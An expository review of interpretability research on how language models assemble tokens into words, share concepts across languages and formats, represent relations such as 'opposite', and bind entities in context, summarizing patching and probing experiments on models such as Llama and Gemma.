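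The assembled vectors can also serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into rows for the input and output tables, briefly trained a small correction and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the assembled vectors, 52.2 for the original model and 47.3 when each new row was the average of the word's token vectors. On Arabic text, the corresponding figures were 53.2, 53.5 and 21.1 per cent.

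### Splits the model never saw

A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, so a model trained on its output isn't trained on other splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models with seven or eight billion parameters questions from 20 benchmarks, with the words either split at random or spelled out character by character. The models had already gone through instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to answer requests.

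| Model | Score kept with random splits | Score kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that scored highest on text split into tokens the standard way also kept the most of their performance when it was split differently. These results are far better than one would guess from the very small model in the previous section, which was trained on standard splits and did badly on others.

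Models without instruction tuning responded badly to oddly split text, but at least one could still recover the words. When a request for a recipe was split into single characters, one untuned model replied "I aam glade tio hear" and continued in that style. Yet when Zheng and colleagues asked the untuned Llama-3.1-8B to repeat an oddly split word, it succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the tuned version (92.0 per cent). Both versions treated the odd split as a spelling mistake. Given a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in an odd split, they picked out the misspelling at about the rate of chance (48.2 and 55.8 per cent). Zheng and colleagues propose that the untuned model then imitates the mistakes it detects, while instruction tuning teaches a model to answer in clean prose whatever the request looks like. Consistent with this, tuning helped a small Llama model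 only when a template marked the request and the answer as separate turns. Without the template, the share of common English words in its output fell from 0.786 to 0.070.

So the models recover the word, but the split leaves traces and affects how well they do some tasks. Spelling words out by character raised Llama-3.1's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5 to 73.5 per cent, and grouping digits in threes from the right raised its accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. These gains show that assembly does not remove every effect of the tokens.

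### A larger unit can still be a word

The experiments so far show that a model combines several tokens into one larger unit, but they don show that this unit is a concept. It could be the word "northeastern", stored as a word. The repetition test even requires the model to represent the specific word, because a meaning shared with "north-easterly" would not be enough to reproduce "northeastern". Recovering "development" from a typing error shows that the unit doesn't depend on exact spelling, but the same would be true of a stored word.

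The vector may also hold the word's meaning. The capitals test suggests that it at least gives access to facts about the thing named. Separating meaning from wording requires a task in which two different words share a meaning, or in which keeping the wording and keeping the meaning require different things of the model. Copying is such a task, because a model can repeat a text exactly or paraphrase it.

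### Two routes for copying

Each attention layer contains several heads. At each position, a head copies some information from selected earlier positions into the current vector. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "waxwing" appeared earlier as "w", "ax", "wing" and the model now reaches "w" again, the head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more likely to come next.

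Copying one token at a time doesn't explain translation, where a word of three tokens may correspond to a word of two. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models have a second type of head that copies whole words. The idea comes from research on reading, which distinguishes a route through letters and sounds from a route straight to the word. A patient described in 1966, whose brain injury had damaged the route through letters and sounds, read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

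Their test for finding the heads uses a prompt of random tokens followed by a name or other multi-token unit, say "waxwing". After a line break come the same random tokens and the first piece, "w". In a second version of the prompt, everything before the line break is replaced by unrelated tokens, so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers take one head's output from the intact prompt, at the token just before the second "w", and patch it into the altered prompt. They then check whether "ax" becomes more likely after "w". A head that had copied only the next token would have contributed "w", which is already there. The concept-copying score of a head *h* is the average gain over 1,024 names *c*:

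concept(*h*) = mean over *c* of [*P*(*c*₂ | *h* patched) − *P*(*c*₂ | no patch)],

where *c*₂ is the second token of the name. The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of names and measures the gain for the very next one, *r*₁:

token(*h*) = mean over *r* of [*P*(*r*₁ | *h* patched) − *P*(*r*₁ | no patch)].

Few heads scored high as both token heads and concept heads, and the two kinds attended to different places. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads mostly to "ane", where the assembled word should be. No head raised the probability of a second random token by even a third as much as the best concept heads did for names, so the concept heads aren't just copying several tokens at a time. But single heads have tiny effects. Even the strongest concept head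 in Llama-2-7b, with about ten times the effect of the next, raised the probability by only 0.0011.

Removing heads in groups gives stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words, followed by either the same list or its translation with the last entry missing. They replaced the output of each of the highest-scoring heads with that head's average output on unrelated text, which removes the information it carried about the list. In Llama-2-7b, removing the two groups had nearly opposite effects.

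| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copying English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translating into English | unaffected | accuracy drops |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | unaffected | accuracy drops |

The model can still copy English words with either set of heads removed, because it can copy them by either route. The difference between the routes is clearer in whole sentences. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b copied "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" as "I have reread my comments on his lines" and continued to paraphrase. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. The other models' rewritten code wasn't equivalent to the original.

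The separation is less clean in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, perhaps because it was trained on far less text than the other models and its two routes had not fully separated. Even in Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads harmed translation less when the French words were single tokens, so token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token.

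The drop in translation has a second possible cause. Some heads carry information about which task the model is doing, and Feucht and colleagues found that removing them also ruins translation. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top task head, so removal alone can't show that concept heads carry meanings. Moving the concept heads' outputs between translation prompts gives better evidence, because it changed the meaning of the answer but not its language. Bau Lab relies on this line of work when it concludes that concepts inside models are not words. The removal experiments support the narrower claim that a model can lose much of its ability to copy exact tokens and still produce related words.

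### Arithmetic with meanings and spellings

The same heads offer a way to look at meaning and spelling separately within one vector. Two matrices in each head, called the value and output matrices, determine what the head writes when it reads a given vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, multiplied these matrices for each of the 80 best concept heads in Llama-2-7b and added the products:

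*L* = Σₕ *O*ₕ*V*ₕ.

Applying *L* to a word's vector keeps mainly what the concept heads would copy from it. A second matrix, built from the 80 best token heads, keeps mainly what those heads would copy.

The concept matrix and the token matrix were both tested with analogies. If the vectors encode "capital of" consistently, then Athens − Greece + China should land closest to Beijing. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 47 per cent with the model's raw vectors and 80 per cent after applying the concept matrix. For capital cities, the arithmetic did as well as asking the model for the answer after giving it five worked examples. The token matrix was better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either matrix, but plural verb forms ("search", "searches") worked only with the token matrix, which makes sense because a verb's ending has more to do with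 agreement than with meaning.

These results come from one model, and the candidates for the nearest neighbour were only the words in each task, which makes the test easier than searching the whole vocabulary. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, selecting heads worked no better than summing all the heads in the model. The term "subspace" is also loose here, because neither matrix strictly confines vectors to a smaller space, although Feucht and colleagues could reduce each matrix to 256 of its 4,096 dimensions without hurting accuracy. They did not show that the two reduced spaces do not overlap.

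Within those limits, the result shows that much of a word's meaning can be extracted separately from much of its spelling, but not that the meaning is independent of the word. The analogy test comes from work on word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector. Those vectors are word labels by design, and they supported the same kind of arithmetic. A harder test would replace "Athens" with a description, such as "the city where the Parthenon stands", and check whether the sum still gives Beijing.

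## Moving a concept between languages and formats

Translation changes the words but keeps the meaning, as does describing Athens as "the city where the Parthenon stands." Translation is easier to test at scale because dictionaries supply thousands of matched words. If a model represents the concept of a book independently of any language, a researcher should be able to take an activation from a German prompt about a book, insert it into a French prompt about something else, and get the model to use the concept of a book there. Below, concepts are in capitals (BOOK) and words are in quotation marks ("Buch").

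### What averaging over languages can show

Suppose we record a model's activation *h* for several concepts in several languages, and measure each activation from the average of them all. We can always split it into three parts:

*h*(*c*, *ℓ*) = *a*(*c*) + *b*(*ℓ*) + *i*(*c*, *ℓ*).

The concept part *a*(*c*) is the average for concept *c* over all the languages, and the form part *b*(*ℓ*) is the average for language *ℓ* over all the concepts. The interaction *i*(*c*, *ℓ*) is what remains, such as anything about "Buch" that doesn't follow from its meaning BOOK and being German. If there is no interaction, concept and language are fully separable, and swapping the German part for the French part turns the vector for any German word into the vector for its French counterpart. No single swap works for every word when the interaction is large.

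Two invented codes with three numbers per vector show the difference.

| | Separable code | Entangled code |
|---|---|---|
| German "Buch" | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| French "livre" | (1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, −1) |
| German "Zitrone" | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, −1) |
| French "citron" | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) |
| Average for BOOK | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average for LEMON | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

A network can tell books from lemons with either code, provided it also keeps track of the language. In the separable code, the first number distinguishes them in both languages. In the entangled code, the third number distinguishes them, but +1 stands for BOOK in German and LEMON in French. Averaging over languages cancels the form part and the interaction, leaving only *a*(*c*). This preserves the concept in the separable code but removes it in the entangled one. The test is to put such an average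 into a running model and see whether the model can still name the concept.

### From lemons to books

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama-2-7b. Each prompt gives five single-word translations and then a new word to translate, such as `English: "cloud" - Français: "`. The right continuation is "nu", the first token of "nuage". Since many concepts have several names (a shop in French can be "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique"), they looked up the alternatives in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and summed the probabilities of their first tokens.

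In the first experiment, one prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word, and the other asked for the Chinese translation of a French word. Dumas and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of the German–Italian prompt into the same place in the French–Chinese prompt, one layer at a time. With BOOK in the first prompt and LEMON in the second, the typical result over 200 pairs of prompts was as follows.

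| Layer of the patch | What the model then produced |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | LEMON in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | LEMON in Italian ("limone") |
| 17–31 | BOOK in Italian ("libro") |

By layer 12, the last position in the prompt already holds the output language. The concept reaches it only from about layer 16, so patching that position between these layers changes the language but not the concept. This order applies to the last position, where the model forms its answer. The concept is present earlier in the prompt, at the word to be translated, and attention has to move it to the last position.

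To move the concept without the language, Dumas and colleagues patched at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through all later ones. The model then gave BOOK in Chinese with high probability for every starting layer from 0 to 15. Starting after layer 15 was too late because the prompt's last position had already collected the original concept.

The results so far fit two explanations. The model may represent BOOK independently of German, or it may represent a specifically German BOOK and have a separate procedure for translating from German into Chinese. To distinguish these, Dumas and colleagues took BOOK from five prompts with inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged the activations, and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt. If concept and language were entangled, they expected averaging to produce a jumbled representation.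 Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't raise it, so the gain came from mixing languages. They compare the effect to a majority vote, which is plausible, since an ambiguous word in one language often has an unambiguous translation in another.

The average also beat a single language in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was built to be multilingual. Dumas and colleagues report that their observations also extend to Gemma 2 2B.

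Naming a concept takes only one token, so they also had Llama-2-7b write definitions. In a prompt that asked for a word's definition, they replaced the word's activations with the averaged ones, and a separate model compared the result with BabelNet's definitions. The patched model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it wrote when given the word, and averaging over several languages worked slightly better than using one. Activations from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well. The definition test matters because a model can translate well without sharing what it knows, as Howe and Wingate's models did. To define "book", the model has to get information about books from the patched-in vector.

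The averaging experiment is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so part of the gain over a German-only patch could come from the Chinese word itself. Averaging could also work without a representation shared across languages. Suppose each word had its own slot, with "Buch" as (1, 0, 0, 0), "livre" as (0, 1, 0, 0), "Zitrone" as (0, 0, 1, 0) and "citron" as (0, 0, 0, 1). "Buch" and "livre" would have nothing in common, yet the averages for BOOK and LEMON, (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½), would still differ. A model with one route from "Buch" to the Chinese word and another from "livre" could translate the BOOK average if half-strength inputs were enough to activate each route.

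If the slots were wholly separate, "Buch" would be no more similar to "livre" than to "citron". Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made the equivalent comparison for sentences in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, using the last-token vectors of 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. In Llama-2, Llama-3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, a sentence was closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. Together, the two studies are good evidence that these models share a substantial concept part between languages, at least for simple, common concepts. They don't show that the interaction is zero, and Dumas and colleagues leave open whether models also adapt a concept to each language in subtler ways.

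This only seems to conflict with Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts didn't carry over between copies of English. Those facts concerned invented names, while "book" and "lemon" occur throughout the web, often beside their translations. A model can share a common concept between languages without sharing a fact it was trained on in only one of them.

### Is the common code English?

A stronger claim is that models work through English, translating other languages into it and back. This claim comes from experiments by Wendler and colleagues (2024) on simple word tasks in Llama-2. They read the middle layers with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the unembedding as if it came from the last layer. According to Wu and colleagues, the activations were closer to English tokens than to tokens of the output language, even when neither the question nor the answer was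 in English.

Wu and colleagues found the same in ordinary text. They gave 1,000 truncated passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3 and, at each layer, compared the probability of the actual next token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither token could be read from the activations. After layer 17 the English token was more probable, and the Chinese one overtook it only at layer 31, near the end of the network. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through activations closer to Chinese. In BLOOM, whose training data was more evenly divided among languages, no language dominated the middle layers, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But BLOOM, like the other models, still had similar vectors for a sentence and its translation. Models evidently don't need English or any other pivot language to share concepts between languages.

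Readouts like these show only which tokens an activation resembles. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* adds an intervention, again using the J-lens. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the readout included the English tokens "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The readout also included the word "Chinese", which suggests that the model represented the content and the output language separately.

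It is tempting to conclude that Claude thinks in English and translates at the end, but similar token vectors could produce the same results. The directions for "big" and 大 probably have a large part in common and differ mostly in a part that marks the language. A readout scores each token by multiplying its vector *u* with the activation *h*. Suppose *h* contains only the common part *s*, the two language parts are perpendicular to it, and the English vector is 1.2 times as long as the Chinese one would be with the same proportions. Then

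*u*(big) · *h* = 1.2 |*s*|²  and  *u*(大) · *h* = |*s*|².

"Big" ranks highest although nothing in the activation is English. The exchange would also work, because replacing "big" with "long" also replaces the part that "big" shares with 大. The reversal in Baichuan-2 does not settle the question either, because the tokens of whichever language dominated training could have the longer vectors.

The antonym experiment is therefore good evidence that something the English and Chinese words have in common determines the answer, but much weaker evidence that what they share is English. A fairer test would give all token vectors the same length and repeat the exchange with Chinese directions. If the English directions still worked better, the claim about English would be better supported.

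Another experiment in the same Claude study shows that the model represents the language of a text in more than one way. Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Over eight passages, answers that required naming or reasoning about the language nearly always followed the swap, while continuations hardly changed. The form part of an activation thus includes both the information the model uses to name or reason about the language and whatever keeps it writing in the right language, and one can change without the other.

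### Sums, code, pictures and sounds

Languages are an easy case in one respect, because training data contains so many translations. Wu and colleagues extend the claim to other kinds of input. Their semantic hub hypothesis holds that a model places inputs with similar meanings near one another in its middle layers, whatever form they come in. They borrow the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and so on. For two matching inputs *x* and *y* of different kinds, and a third input *y*′ of the same kind as *y* but unrelated in meaning, the hypothesis predicts

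sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) > sim(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*′)),

where "sim" is cosine similarity.

Shared vocabulary alone can satisfy this inequality. "5+3" and "five plus three" have similar vectors, but so do "5" and "five" before the network has computed anything. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared "5+3" with expressions such as "two plus six", which have the same value but different numbers. These pairs were less similar than exact translations but more similar than pairs with different values. Number size could still confound this comparison, because sums with equal values tend to contain numbers of similar size.

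The best control uses sentences matched with formulas in a logical notation. "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" is paired with a formula that lists Eleanor as the seller, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. For 2,233 such sentences with two names, the researchers swapped the names in the formula, which made it wrong but kept exactly the same words. In every model except BLOOM, the sentence's vector was still closer to the correct formula's vector, even after the researchers shuffled the order of the formula's parts. BLOOM did little better than chance. Comparing word lists couldn't have separated the two formulas, so the other models' vectors must reflect who did what to whom.

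In code, middle-layer activations often resembled an English paraphrase of what came next. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's activations were closer to "and" than to the token that followed. Before a function argument, they were closer to the argument's name, such as "end", than to the expression the programmer had written. For images, Wu and colleagues used models that cut a picture into patches and process each patch like a token. The vectors for photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions. When the picture was a plain block of colour, the colour's English name was the nearest word in the vocabulary for up to about a fifth of the patches, depending on the layer.

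They then used English words to steer the processing of each kind of input. The figures below are for the best strength or layer they tried.

| Input | Change made with English words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad" | Shifts the tone of the continuation about as well as the same words in the text's own language |
| Sums such as "4=1+3" | Shift the next number down by one | Model writes "2" and then "+1" in over 90% of cases |
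| Python's "range(end)" | Add "start" and subtract "end" | Model writes "range(0, end)" in up to 67% of cases |
| Picture with two colours | Replace one colour's patches with the word for a third colour | Model names the new colour and the untouched one in over 80% of cases |
| Animal sounds | Replace the animal's name with that of a mammal or non-mammal | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" move in the expected direction |

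The sums are weaker evidence of an effect on the model's reasoning than Wu and colleagues argue. Once the model has written "4=1+2", it can read its own text and add the missing "+1", as it would if a person had typed the sum. The Python result is stronger because the vectors for "start" and "0" are unlikely to be similar as tokens, which makes the result hard to explain by overlapping vocabulary. The picture test also checks whether the patch merely made the model more likely to say "green", since that would have spoiled its answer about the second colour too. However, the test covered only 48 combinations of four basic colours, and the vision model couldn't reliably recognize other colours.

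All these interventions use English words, so none can show that the hub is independent of words. They show that vectors from English text have the expected effects on numbers, code, pictures and sounds. We would see these effects whether the model's shared representation is independent of words or consists of English labels that the model attaches to everything it processes.

### "Opposite of" in three formats

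Besides things such as books and lemons, a model has to represent relations, such as the one between "hot" and "cold", and work out from a few examples in a prompt which relation a task calls for. The best-known representation of such a task is Todd and colleagues' function vector. To build one, a researcher gives the model a prompt with correct examples (hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?) and a corrupted version (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?). The researcher then scores each attention head much as Feucht and colleagues did, by patching its average output on correct prompts into the corrupted one and measuring how much the probability of "dirty" rises. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. Adding it to the model's hidden state on a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", can make the model answer "slow".

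Because function vectors work in many contexts, researchers have often taken them to represent the relation itself. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) tested this in two Llama 3.1 models by presenting the same relation as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple choice. The vectors for open questions grouped by relation across languages. The multiple-choice vectors formed a separate group, in which the vectors for antonyms resembled those for categories (table → furniture).

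They then chose heads by a different method. For each head, they made a table of how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and compared it with an ideal table containing 1 where two prompts shared a relation and 0 elsewhere. They used the heads whose tables best matched the ideal, by rank correlation, to make what they call a concept vector. For antonyms and categories, concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between multiple choice and open questions. Some of this agreement is expected because the heads were selected for it, so the effects of the vectors are more informative.

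*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), a follow-up with seven relations and four models, tested this on ambiguous prompts. One prompt gave three pairs of opposites, two translations from English into French, and then "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the first piece of "salé", and 2 per cent to "sweet". The researchers then added vectors taken from antonym examples in each format. The table shows the token whose probability rose most and the increase in percentage points.

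| Source of the antonym examples | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions in French | "su" (+31), apparently the start of "sucré" | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector encodes the format of its examples as well as the relation. When extracted from French examples, it produces a French opposite, and when extracted from multiple-choice examples, it produces the bracket that begins an answer such as "(d)". Function vectors for the same relation in open and multiple-choice format were nearly perpendicular, so in the decomposition above they can share only a small concept part. The concept vector produces "sweet" in every case. In the 2025 experiments, concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts had barely worked, so the improvement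 may be partly due to the later study's tuning of the strength and number of heads for each model.

But concept vectors are less effective than function vectors at producing right answers. In the 2025 study, on prompts with no examples, function vectors produced the right answer about 50 per cent of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model and 58 per cent in the 70-billion one, compared with 14 and 2 per cent for concept vectors. The two kinds of vector also come from mostly different heads. The lists of the 20 best heads for each kind shared at most four in any of the four models. The representation of "opposite" that depends least on wording seems not to be the one a model mainly uses to answer questions about opposites. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads might detect the relation so that the function heads can apply it, or that they might be a backup that matters little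 while the main mechanism is working. The 2025 study found correct concept vectors on some questions that the model got wrong, which fits either account.

In their 2025 experiments, Opiełka and colleagues found no stable vector for the relations "previous" and "next". They tested these with familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday, a → b) and with puzzles in which the answer was the letter or word just before or after an asterisk in a jumbled row. The best head's match with the ideal table was at most 0.16, compared with 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation. Prompts grouped by the kind of list or puzzle rather than by relation. The larger model still answered 98 per cent of the list questions and 62 per cent of the puzzles correctly, so it had some way of solving them without a common vector.

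Opiełka and colleagues connect this to poor generalization. The model was shown that "abc" becomes "abd" and had to change another string in the same way, using an alphabet printed in the prompt. It was right 35 per cent of the time with the normal alphabet, 10 per cent with two letters out of order, and zero per cent with ten or more out of order. A model with a general concept of "next" should have been able to apply it to any order given in the prompt.

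The tests could only find linear representations, and the 2026 follow-up left out "previous" and "next", so the result is based on two models from 2024. Interpreting it also requires assuming that the tasks share a concept. Knowing that Tuesday follows Monday means recalling a fixed order, while finding the letter after an asterisk depends on position in the text. English uses "next" for both, but they may share only the word, so a model that represents them separately isn't necessarily missing a concept.

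## Objects tracked in context apart from their names

Books, lemons and opposites are general concepts that a model can learn about in training. A text also introduces particular things that may exist nowhere else. Suppose a model reads:

"Box A holds a pen. Box B holds a ball. What is in Box B?"

To answer, the model has to connect this box with this ball, which researchers call binding. The model learned about boxes and balls in general during training, but nothing about this Box B, so the connection has to be in its activations. It might make the connection through the name "Box B", or through something that would stay the same if the box had another name or none.

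### Three routes to the ball

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to retrieve the answer. With a positional mechanism, the model identifies that the question is about the second box and retrieves the second object. With a lexical mechanism, it uses the name to retrieve whatever the text bound to "Box B". With a reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that comes from the ball itself. An earlier step has already picked out the ball, so the model only has to find it again in the text.

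All three mechanisms normally lead to "ball", so separating them requires activation patching. The researcher takes the vector from the end of the question in a second text and patches it into the run on the first text, just before the model retrieves its answer. With two boxes there are only two possible answers, so no single second text can tell all three mechanisms apart. Each second text in the table separates one mechanism from the other two, and the table shows what the model should then answer about the first text.

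| Second text and question | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Box B holds a ball. Box A holds a pen." Box B? | pen | ball | ball |
| "Box B holds a pen. Box A holds a ball." Box A? | ball | pen | ball |
| "Box A holds a ball. Box B holds a pen." Box B? | ball | ball | pen |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used longer lists, in which a single patch can give each mechanism its own answer.

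A vector that already contained the answer word would produce the same results as the reflexive mechanism. To rule this out, they changed the answer in the second text to a word missing from the first, such as "key" in our example. Patching at the usual layer did not make Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, give the missing word, but patching one layer later did. So the earlier vector held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

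### Tags without names

The starting point for this research is Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They propose that a model adds a matching tag, called a binding ID, to the vectors of things that belong together. For the two boxes, this gives

*v*(Box A) = *f*(Box A) + *b*₁ and *v*(pen) = *g*(pen) + *c*₁,

*v*(Box B) = *f*(Box B) + *b*₂ and *v*(ball) = *g*(ball) + *c*₂.

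The terms *f* and *g* represent the box and its content. The tags *b*₁ and *c*₁ mark the first pair, and *b*₂ and *c*₂ mark the second, regardless of which box and content are in each pair. To answer a question about Box B, the model searches for the content whose tag matches the box's tag.

If this is right, adding *c*₂ − *c*₁ to the pen's vector and subtracting it from the ball's should make the model answer that Box B holds the pen. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30b, a 2023 Meta model, with people and countries instead of objects and boxes ("Alice lives in the capital city of France"). They estimated the difference between the tags by averaging over 500 samples.

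| Tags exchanged | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy here measures agreement with the original text, so a score near zero means the model swapped the two countries. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

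The tags also worked across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 88 per cent with the task's own tags, 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruit, 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent with tags from a task with longer, more natural biographies. Guessing would give 33 per cent.

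A tag that can link a shape to its colour or Alice to France evidently contains little about their names or about the things themselves. It marks Box B as belonging to the second pair in this passage, but the box's name is still in the same vector. The model also has to use the words "Box B" in the question to find the right tag, so retrieval still depends on names. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model bound things differently, so the mechanism isn't universal.

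### Looking back for the answer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe how a model uses such tags, which they call ordering IDs because each tag records whether something came first or second among its kind. In the two-box text, the steps would be as follows.

1. While reading, the model stores the box's ordering ID at the word "ball", together with the ball's own ordering ID. The first serves as an address and the second as the payload, the information to be fetched.
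2. The question gives the last token a copy of Box B's ordering ID, which serves as a pointer. Attention matches pointer to address and brings back the payload, "second content".
3. This payload becomes a new pointer, and a second lookback uses it to fetch the word "ball".

The model thus handles "second content" before it has the word. A second text can test this: "Box B holds a key. Box A holds a cup". When the question is about Box B, the answer is "key", the first content. Copying the last vector from this run into the original run before the final lookback should transfer only "first content". The model should then answer "pen", the first content in the original text, rather than "key". A lexical mechanism would have kept the original answer, "ball".

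Prakash and colleagues found this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. When the first story's answer was coffee and the second's was tea, patching between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer beer, the other drink in the first story. Patching after layer 56 produced tea in all 80 cases. They used only stories that the model answered correctly, so these figures describe how the model reaches correct answers but don't measure how often it does.

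These results are strong evidence for an intermediate step that doesn't contain the answer word. But with two characters, "first" and "second" are enough to identify everything, and an ordering ID works less well for longer lists.

### When the name does the work

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of up to 20 groups, each with two or three bound items. The positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers fell close to the right position, so the positional signal may have indicated roughly where the right group was without identifying it exactly.

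The lexical and reflexive mechanisms supply the missing precision, and word order affects which matters more. In "Box A holds a pen", the content comes after the name, so the vector at "pen" can include "Box A" and the lexical mechanism can find it. In "The pen is in Box A", the model reads "pen" before "Box A", so it must rely more on the reflexive mechanism. Lexical retrieval therefore dominates in the middle of long lists when the answer comes last in its group. When the answer came in the middle of a group of three, the model used both mechanisms.

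They combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the *i*-th possible answer:

score(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*].

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places in the list picked out by position, name and pointer. *N* is a bell curve centered on *p*, and it is wider when *p* is near the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights for name and pointer also vary with place in the list.

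The formula's weights were fitted to Gemma's behaviour under patching. On new combinations of places, the similarity between its predictions and the model's actual probabilities averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). Leaving out the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75 when the answer came last in its group, but only from 0.95 to 0.94 when it came first.

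The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also explains what happens when the patched vector comes from a question about someone who doesn't appear in the first text. The lexical mechanism has no match, so the model relies on position instead, with noisy results.

The label "lexical" may be too specific. The text and the question used the same word for each name, so the mechanism could be matching either words or their meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results when they varied the phrasing around the names ("is stored in", "ended up in"), but they didn't vary the names. Asking about a sofa after a text about a couch would separate the two possibilities.

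### Two pens with one name

A representation of a particular pen should distinguish it from other pens. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while studying boxes whose contents change in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*

They first tested whether the model keeps a running record of what is in every box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token of the query detected whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Probes for the location of every mentioned object, regardless of which box the query named, stayed below 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. The model seems to gather what it needs about one box when the query arrives, instead of keeping track of all the boxes throughout.

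Removal is tied especially closely to the object's word. After "Remove the pen from Box A", the vector at the word "pen" carries what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag, which makes "pen" a less likely answer later. They could also read the removal from the vector at the box's label, but the object returned as an answer only when they erased the removal information at the object's word.

In the usual test, each kind of object appears only once, so suppressing the word for a removed object gives the right answer. It gives the wrong answer when Box A and Box B each hold a pen and only the pen in Box A is removed. In texts of this kind, CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the second object 56 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 27 per cent of the time. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about three quarters of these failures, which links the mistake to the tag.

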